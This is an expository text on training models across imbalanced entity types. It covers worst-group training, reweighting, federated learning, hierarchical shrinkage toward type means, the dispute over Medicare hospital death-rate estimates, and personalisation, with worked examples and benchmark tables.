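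In one sepsis dataset, 7.4% of patients died. Balancing the outcomes multiplies the odds of death in the training data by about 12.5, so a model may predict a 40% risk for a patient whose true risk is 5%. Developers who want to detect more cases can often lower the decision threshold of a well-calibrated model instead.

Balancing types instead of outcomes is milder but can also affect calibration. Suppose 8% of type A and 20% of type B die, and the model's inputs don't reveal the type. If 90% of the population is type A and 10% is type B, the overall death rate is 9.2%, but a model trained with equal total weight on each type would predict 14% on average.

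### Oversampling one series

A forecaster can treat each time series as its own entity type. *Time Series Data Augmentation as an Imbalanced Learning Problem* (Cerqueira, Moniz and colleagues, 2024) treats one series in a large collection as the target and all the others as the majority. The method cuts every series into short windows and uses SMOTE to add synthetic windows for the target until its windows make up half the training set. It then trains boosted trees on the full set.

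The researchers did this for each of 5,502 series in seven collections, including taxi demand, road traffic and solar energy. SMOTE had the best average rank of the six methods they compared. A statistical test gave a 0.99 probability that it beat an ordinary pooled model by more than 5%. Removing other series' windows instead did worse than the pooled model, as did training on the target alone, so the other series contained useful information.

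The experiments did not include plain copies of the target's windows, so the gain may come from the extra weight rather than the synthetic data. Cerqueira and colleagues varied the amount of oversampling in only one collection, and the best result there came when the target made up about a third of the records, not half.

Each resulting model did worse on other series than on its target, so a company with 2,000 products would need 2,000 models. The method uses the pooled data to help train a separate model for each entity, rather than to produce one model that performs better on all entities.

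### Worst-group training

Fixed weights can overshoot. Suppose B's inputs in the two-slope example have variance 4 instead of 1, so that B's error is $4(b-1)^2$. Equal weights now give a slope of 1.2 and errors of 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B, which makes A the worst-served type. Worst-group training, also called group DRO, avoids this by minimising the highest error directly:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

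In this case it gives a slope of 1.33 and an error of 0.44 for both types. A developer could get the same slope by weighting A at two thirds and B at one third, but would have to know those weights beforehand.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, find the weights during training. Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each type and repeats four steps:

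1. Draw a type at random, and then a record of that type.
2. Multiply the type's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's error on the record and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the error on the record, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

Worst-group training increases the weight on an entity type with high error until its error is no longer the highest. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the error is convex in the model's parameters (it has a single valley), training with some set of fixed weights gives the same solution. The error of a neural network is not convex, so such weights may not exist.

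The method needs a type label for every training record, though not for new cases. It also uses training error, which can be misleadingly low for small types because the model can overfit their few records. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each type's error, where $n_g$ is its number of records and $C$ is a constant chosen by the developer. On one image data set, this raised the lowest group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When $C$ was too large, the model did better on small groups but worse on larger ones.

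### Networks that fit every training record

A large network can often fit its training data perfectly. If the training error is zero for every entity type, every weighted average of those errors is also zero, and so is the highest error. Ordinary training, reweighting and worst-group training then have the same minimum.

In classification, weights can lose their effect even before the error reaches zero. Let $m$ be a record's margin, which measures how strongly the network favours the correct answer. For large margins the usual training error is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a factor $c$ gives

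$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log c)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. That matters when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. An unregularised network that classifies everything correctly keeps increasing its margins as training continues.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how often a network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the two. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, because it stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

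This makes weights awkward to use, because their effect depends on the size of a penalty that developers usually choose for other reasons. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced it on a small scale. These experiments weighted classes, but the same argument applies to entity types. It doesn't apply to a model that cannot fit all its training data, such as the single line in the two-slope example, where weights matter however long training lasts.

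Worst-group training has the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. With standard settings, ordinary and worst-group training both fitted the training data almost perfectly and reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test set. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, worst-group training reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Stopping early worked about as well as the penalty. When the network can't fit every training record, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong.

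Undersampling is less sensitive to these settings because the discarded records can't affect the model. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier, discarding records until all groups are equally large can reduce the worst group's error if the inputs have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

### Comparisons on standard benchmarks

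Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on CelebA and two other data sets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction, but not always. For reweighting, the researchers drew records from every group with equal probability.

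| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Reweighting | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Average accuracy | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On MultiNLI, reweighting lowered both.

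*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reported a much smaller advantage over simpler methods. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times and added a fourth data set, CivilComments, in which the model must recognise toxic comments. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

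| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Undersampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Worst-group | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Worst-group training leads only because of its results on MultiNLI. On the other three data sets its mean is 81.3, the same as reweighting and slightly below undersampling at 82.2. Undersampling also used only about 5,500 of the CelebA images (3.4%) and took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. It probably did this well on so little data because the networks were pretrained on large general collections of images or text. Discarding data would hurt a model trained from scratch on hospital records more.

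Ordinary training also scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than in the earlier study. The most likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings. Much of the apparent benefit of a special training method can therefore depend on how carefully researchers tune the ordinary method they compare it with.

Group labels mattered most for choosing the final model. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, the mean score for the worst group fell by 10 points for undersampling, 15 for worst-group training and 17 for reweighting. A developer with few group labels is therefore better off using them for validation first. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, undersampling lost 1.5 points, worst-group training 10 and reweighting 12.

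Groups in these benchmarks combine a trait with the correct answer, such as "blond" and "male". A cue that works for the common groups fails for the rare ones, and balancing the groups makes that cue less useful. Hospitals and river basins may not differ in this way, so balancing them may not produce similar gains.

### Patient groups in hospital records

These methods have helped much less on medical records. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested them on five prediction tasks, including death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. The data came from Stanford's hospitals (212,140 patients), a Boston hospital (21,139) and the eICU database (30,680). Patient groups were defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

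One study compared an ordinary pooled model with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, five versions of worst-group training, and selecting the model that performed best for its worst-served group. With few exceptions, none of these methods beat the pooled model. In the Stanford mortality task, balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and separate models improved it for two of the younger age groups. For readmission, no method improved on the pooled model. Given the number of comparisons, chance could explain some of the exceptions.

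The pooled model's performance gaps did not follow group size, which may partly explain why balancing helped so little. In the Stanford mortality task, the AUC was 0.82 for 8,189 Black patients and 0.80 for 111,452 White patients. The data sets were also large, and Pfohl and colleagues caution that the methods might help more with small samples, simpler models or extreme imbalance.

Worst-group training has a particular problem with rare outcomes. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that simply predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have a training error of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. Training that targets the highest error will therefore concentrate on the oldest patients, even if it can barely improve their predictions. One of the five versions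 subtracts the unavoidable part of each group's error. When the researchers grouped patients by age, this version did the least damage to predictions for younger patients, but it still did not generally beat pooled training.

More recent evidence gives little reason to expect better results in clinics. Tseng and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of bias mitigation and rated 11 as preliminary and five as clinically validated. None had reached use in real care. One study balanced men and women in a sample of knee patients but never trained an unbalanced model for comparison, so it is unknown whether balancing helped.

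### Training across sites without sharing records

Hospitals often can't share patient records, and phone users may not want to. In *federated learning*, the records stay where they are. A central server sends the current model to a number of sites, each site trains it on its own records for a while, and the server averages the resulting models. The aim is usually to minimise

$$\sum_k p_k F_k(\theta), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n},$$

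where $F_k$ is the average error at site $k$, $n_k$ its number of records and $n$ the total. This is the ordinary pooled objective, with sites in place of types. Keeping the data separate protects privacy but does nothing about the imbalance.

Giving every site the same weight helps small sites but not rare types of site. If nine hospitals follow $y = 2x$ and one follows $y = x$, the best shared slope is still 1.9. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, that weighting devices equally worked well on training data but less well on test data, probably because the model overfitted devices with few records.

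#### Agnostic federated learning

Record counts can also be a poor guide to who will use the model. A phone may take part in training only while it is charging and online, for example. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, therefore prepare for any mixture of sites:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(\theta), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

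The worst mixture puts all its weight on the site with the highest error, so training for the worst mixture is worst-group training with sites as the groups. A developer who knows roughly which mixtures are plausible can limit $\lambda$ to those.

Mohri and colleagues prove that ordinary federated training can produce a higher error at the worst site than agnostic training does, even with unlimited data. Their example has two equally large sites and a yes-or-no outcome, which is always yes at site 1 and yes half the time at site 2. The model has no input that separates the sites. Ordinary training predicts yes with a probability of 75%. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is 0.29 at site 1 and 0.84 at site 2. The agnostic model predicts yes with a probability of 50%, and its error is 0.69 at both sites.

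The highest error falls by 0.14, but site 1's error rises by 0.41. The model's predictions for site 1 are now no better than a coin toss, even though the outcome there never varies. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much site 2's benefit matters, which the proof does not address.

Another problem is that the theoretical guarantee depends on the smallest number of records at any site, as *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out. A phone may have only a few hundred, so the paper combines devices into larger domains. The developer must then decide which devices to group together, much as with entity types. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats the true mixture of sites as unknown and possibly different from the one their record counts suggest.

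#### q-fair federated learning

Li and colleagues propose a compromise with an adjustable number $q$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(\theta)^{q+1}.$$

In the gradient, each site has an effective weight of $p_k F_k^q$. A site with twice the error of another counts twice as much per record when $q = 1$, and four times as much when $q = 2$. Setting $q$ to zero gives ordinary federated training, and a very large $q$ approaches the agnostic method.

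In the two-slope example, $q = 1$ gives a slope of 1.68, with errors of 0.11 for A and 0.46 for B. The average error over records is 0.14. With $q = 5$, the slope is 1.55 and the errors are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, close to the equal errors that worst-group training would produce.

Each selected site trains the model on its own records, multiplies the resulting change by $F_k^q$, and sends the result to the server, along with a number that the server uses to set the size of the combined step. Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, vehicle sensor data, tweets and lines from Shakespeare's plays, and averaged the results over five random splits of each data set. The arrows show the change in accuracy from $q = 0$ to the chosen $q$.

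| Data | $q$ | Average | Worst 10% of devices | Best 10% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The gain is clearest for the vehicle sensors, where the worst devices improved by 27 points and the rest lost almost nothing. In the tweets, the extremes of 16% and 100% suggest that many users had only a few test records, so part of the spread is probably due to chance. The best $q$ varied from 0.001 to 5, so a developer has to train and compare several models.

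### Fairness across locations

For predictions on a map, the entity types are regions, whose boundaries are often arbitrary. Accuracy by region matters for satellite maps of crops, for example, because these maps can inform subsidies and farm insurance (*Referee-Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Locational Fairness*, 2024).

Xie and colleagues (2022) developed a two-level method for this problem, and *B-Fair* (2026) describes the method as usable with any kind of model. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it separates the goal of fairness from that of accurate prediction, so the two compete less during training. The fairness measure doesn't need to have a gradient, so developers can use measures that ordinary training can't minimise directly.

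Whether a model looks fair can depend on how the map is divided into regions. If its error rate is 10% in both western quarters of a square map and 20% in both eastern quarters, comparing north with south shows no gap, but comparing east with west shows a gap of ten points. *B-Fair* reports that earlier work could make a model look fair or unfair under different divisions of the map without losing accuracy. A developer who trains for one division should therefore test the model on others.

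### Who pays for a smaller gap

A gap can close because the worse-served type improves, because the better-served type gets worse, or both. In the two-slope example, equal weights close a gap of 0.80, with 0.56 coming from B improving and 0.24 from A getting worse.

Li and colleagues' comparison with the agnostic method shows a similar split in real images. Their model classified shirts, pullovers and T-shirts, with each kind of clothing at a different site. Increasing $q$ from 0 to the larger of two tested values raised accuracy for shirts from 66.0% to 74.7% and lowered it for T-shirts from 85.9% to 78.7%. The gap shrank by 15.9 points, 8.7 from the gain for shirts and 7.2 from the loss for T-shirts. Accuracy for pullovers also fell by 6.6 points, and average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 77.1%.

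The fall in average accuracy is easy to underestimate when the rare type makes up very little of the data. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images. If the test images have the same mix and blond men are the worst-served group both before and after, Sagawa and colleagues' 41-point gain in worst-group accuracy means three or four fewer errors among blond men per 1,000 test images. The two-point fall in average accuracy means 20 more errors overall. That may still be worthwhile if errors on the rare type do much more harm, or if the type will be more common among future users.

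*Levelling down* means reducing a gap only by making the better-served type worse off. Requiring equal errors can cause it when one type is harder to predict. If B's outcomes in the two-slope example contain noise with variance 1.5 and A's contain none, B's error can never fall below 1.5.

| Approach | Slope | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.9 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
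| Equal weights | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Worst-group training | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Equal errors required | 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

Worst-group training stops at a slope of 1, where B's error is as low as it can be, but the last 0.25 reduction in B's error raises A's error by 0.75. Requiring equal errors pushes the slope down to 0.75, which removes the gap by making predictions worse for both types than at a slope of 1. Pfohl and colleagues warn that fairness constraints often have this effect in medicine, where they can reduce accuracy or calibration for every group, including the one they were supposed to help.

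## Partial pooling in hierarchical models

Reweighting and worst-group training leave every entity with the same parameters, so improving predictions for one type often worsens them for another. A *hierarchical model* gives each entity its own parameters but assumes that all of these parameters come from one distribution. It estimates each entity's parameters partly from that entity's records and partly from other entities' records, which is known as *partial pooling* or *shrinkage*.

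The simplest case is an average, such as the length of stay at each hospital in a network. The estimate for one hospital is

$$B \cdot (\text{entity mean}) + (1-B)\cdot(\text{overall mean}), \qquad B = \frac{v}{v + s/n}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the true means between entities, $s$ is the variance of records within an entity, and $n$ is the entity's number of records, so $s/n$ measures the noise in the entity's measured mean. When an entity has many records, $B$ is close to 1 and the estimate is nearly that of a local model. When it has few records, or when entities hardly differ, the estimate is close to the pooled average.

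Suppose $v = 1$, $s = 16$ and the overall mean is 10 days, but one hospital has a true mean of 14. The errors in the table are expected squared errors.

| Records | $B$ | Expected estimate | Error with partial pooling | Error from own records alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 12.0 | 4.25 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 13.2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 13.8 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

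With 4 records, this unusual hospital gets almost the same prediction as a typical one. In *The Geometry of Informativeness*, Lee (2026) treats $B$ as the reliability of a site's estimate and warns that averaging $B$ over sites can hide such cases. If half the hospitals have 4 records and half have 64, $B$ averages 0.5, the same as if they all had 16.

Shrinkage can also change the order of the entities. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate had 29% more cases than expected for its age mix, but with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5%, which moved it from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest rate, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19%.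 Nobody knows the true rates, so the example can't show which order was right.

Fairall and Glinnan (2026) show in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that, unless the modeller has prior information about the overall mean, each entity's weight in the estimate of that mean is proportional to $B$. A hospital with 400 records then counts about five times as much as one with 4, instead of a hundred times as much. This removes most of the advantage of entities with many records, but types with many entities keep their advantage, as they do under equal site weights in federated learning.

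### Why the unusual entity loses

Fairall and Glinnan prove that this $B$ minimises the average squared error over entities when the overall mean is known. The average is

$$(1-B)^2 v + B^2\,\frac{s}{n}.$$

With 4 records per hospital it comes to 0.8, compared with 4 for local estimates and 1 for giving every hospital the overall mean. For one particular hospital, the square of its distance $d$ from the overall mean replaces $v$. Their condition for shrinkage to help that hospital then simplifies to

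$$d^2 < 2v + \frac{s}{n}.$$

In the example, the limit on $d^2$ is 6, so $d$ can be up to about 2.4 days either side of the mean. If the true means follow a normal distribution, nearly 99% of hospitals are within that range. The hospital at 14 days has $d^2 = 16$, so its error rises from 4 to 10.4.

Under the model's assumptions, only about one hospital in 16,000 should be that far out. A network with several of them probably contains a separate type of hospital, in which case the single normal distribution is the wrong model.

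### Stein's result and a limit on the pull

A result from 1961 gives a reason to shrink even without assuming any distribution of entities. Take $k$ entities whose measured means $x_i$ each have a variance of 1, and any fixed guess $\mu$ for the centre. The James–Stein estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = \mu + \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{S}\right)(x_i - \mu), \qquad S = \sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2.$$

The fraction $(k-2)/S$ estimates $1-B$ from the data. With at least three entities, the expected total squared error is below $k$, the total for the unshrunk means, whatever the true means are. If every true mean equals $\mu$, the expected total is 2. A bad guess of $\mu$ makes $S$ large, so the estimates hardly move from the unshrunk means.

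Efron and Morris used 18 baseball players to test a version of shrinkage that estimates the centre from the data. They predicted each player's batting average (hits per attempt) for the rest of the 1970 season from his average over the first 45 attempts. Shrinkage gave each player's own record a weight of only 21%, yet reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

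One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom they included as a known exceptional hitter. Clemente began with 0.400 and hit 0.346 afterwards, but shrinkage predicted 0.290. The guarantee covers the total error across all entities, but the expected error for a single entity can rise to roughly $k/4$ times its unshrunk value, where $k$ is the number of entities. For 18 players, the maximum is 4.6 times.

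The guarantee also assumes that the means are equally precise, which is rarely true when entities have very different numbers of records. Morris and Lysy (2012) study means with unequal precision, including hospital data, and judge estimates by their error averaged over the distribution that the entities come from. A low average error does not ensure a small error for an entity that the distribution describes badly.

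Efron and Morris proposed a remedy in 1972, the *limited-translation estimator*, which shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the entity's own mean. In one version for the baseball data, with a limit of 0.68 standard errors, the prediction for Clemente became 0.351, almost exactly right. The maximum expected error for one player fell from 4.6 to 1.5 times the unshrunk value, and the method kept 80% of the error reduction expected from ordinary shrinkage.

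The same limit in the hospital example would be 1.36 days. With 4 records, the error for the hospital at 14 days would fall from 10.4 to about 4.9, while the average error over all hospitals would rise from 0.8 to about 1.6.

Limiting the pull toward the group mean protects unusual entities without the need to identify them, but it also corrects less for bad luck. Thurman Munson batted 0.178 at the start of the season and 0.316 afterward. Full shrinkage predicted 0.244, while the limited version predicted only 0.218.

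### The dispute over hospital death rates

Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, reported death rates by hospital on its website Hospital Compare. Its hierarchical model for heart attacks adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, then pulled every hospital's estimated death rate toward one national average. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the results against claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals that treated few heart-attack patients, and its predictions improved when they added each hospital's patient volume.

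Some shrinkage is also hardest to avoid in estimates for small hospitals. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a 2012 report to Medicare by a committee of statisticians, gives the example of a hospital with two heart-attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, although its true rate is very unlikely to be outside 5% to 25%. In 2006, a quarter of the hospitals in one national study treated fewer than five Medicare heart-attack patients.

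The argument was therefore mostly about the target. In *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010) also found that busier hospitals had lower death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, although above a certain volume, more patients made no difference.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, propose shrinking each hospital's mortality estimate toward those of hospitals with similar volume. They reject the belief that shrinkage is harmless. A prediction for one small hospital is almost impossible to check because the hospital has so few patients, but adding up the predictions for all small hospitals shows that the national shrinkage target is too low for them.

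They used 377,615 heart-attack cases at 4,289 hospitals, fitting the models to two years of data and testing them on the next six months. In the simplest version, the target changes steadily with the logarithm of volume. They estimated that the same patient's odds of death are about 40% higher at a hospital with 20 cases in three years than at one with 500. A patient with a 15% risk at the larger hospital would have a risk of about 20% at the smaller one.

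A more flexible version that still used volume as its only hospital trait achieved about 85% of the best model's improvement in the log-likelihood of the test outcomes. The best model also used staffing levels and whether the hospital could perform heart procedures. The statistical evidence for the new target is very strong, but the average gain per patient is tiny because most patients go to hospitals large enough that the target matters little.

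The committee saw several problems with using volume. Some small hospitals perform well, and a low-volume target would count against them. Volume may also be a result of quality, if patients avoid a hospital with a poor record. Using the number of beds avoids most of that problem, and George and colleagues found that it is also strongly associated with death rates.

A harder objection is that the adjustment for patients' health may be worse at small hospitals. In George and colleagues' test data, patients at the lowest-volume hospitals were on average six years older than those at the highest-volume ones, and their predicted risk of death was 22%, compared with 13%. If the records miss some of the difference in health, part of the apparent effect of volume is due to the patients' health. The committee neither endorsed nor rejected a volume-based target and asked for more study.

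The right shrinkage target also depends on the purpose of the estimate. A patient choosing a hospital needs the best prediction available, and including hospital volume in the model improves it. A hospital being judged on its own performance can fairly object to a rating based mostly on data from other small hospitals.

Shrunken estimates are also a poor way to find exceptional hospitals, because their variance is $Bv$, less than the true variance $v$. In the example of 4,000 hospitals with 4 records each, about 91 would have a true mean above 12 days, but probably none would have an estimate that high. The committee suggested also publishing estimates of the whole distribution. It cited unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch, who found that hierarchical models had lower error on average but higher error for centres with exceptional performance.

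### A separate mean for each type

In general, the proposal for small hospitals replaces the overall mean with the mean $\mu_g$ of the entity's type:

$$B\cdot(\text{entity mean}) + (1-B)\,\mu_g.$$

Suppose the hospital at 14 days belongs to a type, such as rehabilitation hospitals, with a mean of 13 days and the same variance of 1 between its members. The table gives the expected results with 4 records, including for an unusual rehabilitation hospital whose true mean is 10 days.

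| True mean | Target | Expected estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 (overall) | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| 14 | 13 (type) | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 (overall) | 10.0 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 13 (type) | 12.4 | 5.9 |

The last row is the committee's well-performing small hospital, whose error is now higher than the 4 it would get from its own records alone. Averaged over the whole type, though, shrinking toward the type's own mean gives an error of 0.8, while shrinking toward the overall mean gives 6.6, which is worse than not shrinking at all. This calculation assumes that the type is too rare to affect the overall mean or the estimate of $v$, which is also when a developer is least likely to notice it.

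### Rare types and unknown types

A type's mean has to come from somewhere. If $m$ other hospitals of the type have 4 records each, their average has a variance of

$$\frac{v + s/n}{m} = \frac{5}{m}.$$

The variance of the type's estimated mean is 0.1 with 50 hospitals but 2.5 with two. If the type's true mean is 13, using the overall mean of 10 instead adds a squared bias of 9, so the type's estimated mean is the better target even with two hospitals. The overall mean is better if the true mean is 11, because the squared bias is then only 1. More records from the same two hospitals would reduce the variance, but not below $v/2$.

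A model with another level can make this choice gradually by shrinking the type's mean toward the overall mean. If the variance between types is 2.5 and the observed type average is 13, the target is 11.5 for a type with two hospitals and 12.9 for a type with fifty. The rare type is still pulled toward the common ones, but less than before. With only three or four types, the estimate of the variance between types is very uncertain, and the modeller's prior assumption about it can largely determine the result.

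Cancer researchers face this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several small groups of patients, often with a shared mutation. *From mechanism to phenotype* (2026), a review of these trials, stresses that partial pooling requires *exchangeability*, meaning that before seeing the results, researchers have no reason to expect one group to differ from another in a particular direction. The review also warns that Bayesian models do not solve the problem of small samples. They rely more on prior assumptions when data are scarce, which makes estimates steadier but not necessarily more precise.

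If nobody has recorded the types, a modeller can shrink each estimate toward a value predicted from the available traits. The modeller can also use a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, which allows for occasional extreme entities and shrinks their estimates less. George and colleagues also mention models that sort hospitals into clusters during fitting. But with only 4 noisy records, an unusual hospital still looks much like an ordinary one that had a few long stays.

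The precision of an entity's own estimate is one trait that is always available. The standard formula assumes that precision carries no information about the true mean. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) shows that this assumption is often false. Chen uses estimates of how well children from poor families do as adults, depending on the American neighbourhood where they grew up. Neighbourhoods with few poor families have noisier estimates but tend to offer better prospects. Ordinary shrinkage therefore makes these neighbourhoods look worse than they are, whereas it made small hospitals look better.

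Chen's method lets the target and the spread around it vary with the standard error. In simulations based on 15 measures of children's prospects, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures. In selecting the neighbourhoods with the best prospects, ordinary shrinkage sometimes did worse than the raw estimates. Chen's method needs enough entities to estimate how the target changes with the standard error, and it can't separate two types with equally noisy data.

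### Small and atypical sites in recent work

Recent medical studies mostly support sharing information with small sites. *Exploring the limits of localization* (2026) predicted acute kidney injury in a national network of hospitals that pool surgical data. Multi-centre models had a higher AUC than local models at every centre. Multi-centre models trained without sharing records beat local models at the vast majority of hospitals, and the gains were largest at hospitals with fewer cases. These models did not use the shrinkage formula, so the results support borrowing data in general but give little evidence about how far to pull each site's estimate toward the overall average.

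*Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* (2026) used a hierarchical model to compare centres by whether their patients received a kidney transplant. Estimates for small centres generally moved furthest toward the mean, while those for many large centres hardly moved. The partial pooling formula guarantees roughly this pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that the small centres' new estimates are more accurate.

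For a site with no records, $B$ is zero, and the model can predict only from the patient's characteristics and the overall mean. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) compares ordinary regression with a mixed-effects model, a hierarchical regression that has shared coefficients plus an adjustment for each site. The expected squared error at a new site is the sum of error in the shared coefficients, variation between sites and variation between patients. In the length-of-stay example, the last two add up to $1 + 16 = 17$ for either model, so the mixed-effects model can have a lower expected error only if it estimates the shared coefficients better.

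The paper tested this on lengths of stay in the eICU database by holding out the hospitals with the most atypical averages. The mixed-effects model generally predicted better, especially when the shared coefficients were hard to estimate, but it still could not predict how a held-out hospital differed from the rest. For a hospital like the one at 14 days, variation between hospitals contributes 16 to the error instead of 1, and that contribution starts to fall only when the hospital supplies its own records.

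## Personalised models built on a pooled one

The shrinkage formula suits models in which each entity has a few parameters, such as an average or a slope. A neural network can have millions of parameters, so developers usually personalise it in other ways. They can supply an entity's traits as inputs, continue training a pooled model on the entity's own records, train initial weights that adapt quickly, or combine several models. All of these methods still draw on the pooled data and can favour the common types.

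### Traits as inputs

The simplest method adds fixed traits, such as a basin's soil type or a patient's sex, to the model's inputs. The model can then make specific predictions for an entity with no records, provided its traits are known. But the model learns a trait's effect by comparing entities, so many records from a few rural hospitals are not enough to learn the effect of being rural. If the model also has twenty other traits, every hospital has a unique combination, and a flexible network can memorise the hospitals without learning that effect.

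Adding traits to a model can even make its predictions worse for a small group. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an invented example with a linear classifier and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has an illness.

| Group | People | True outcome | Errors without traits | Errors with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Healthy | 0 | 24 |
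| Young men | 25 | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | Healthy | 0 | 0 |

The best model without traits predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. The personalised model adds together one term for age and one for sex. This sum cannot be high for young men and older women but low for young women and older men, so the model must get at least one group wrong. The total error is lowest if that is the smallest group. A separate term for each combination of age and sex would solve the problem, but the term for young women would be based on only 24 people.

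If nobody has recorded the traits, a model can infer them from behaviour. Many recommender systems do this by *collaborative filtering*. The system learns a list of numbers $z_u$ for each user and $h_i$ for each item, and predicts the user's interest as

$$s(u,i) = z_u^\top h_i.$$

A recommender can personalise for every user, but it estimates the numbers that represent someone with five ratings from only those five. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Recommendation Biases via Group-Alignment and Global-Uniformity in Representation Learning*, trained three recommenders on book data from the Chinese website Douban. The recommendations were worse for inactive users than for active ones, and popular books appeared in them more often than in users' actual choices. Recommending a popular book can make it even more popular, which increases the imbalance in the next round of training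 data.

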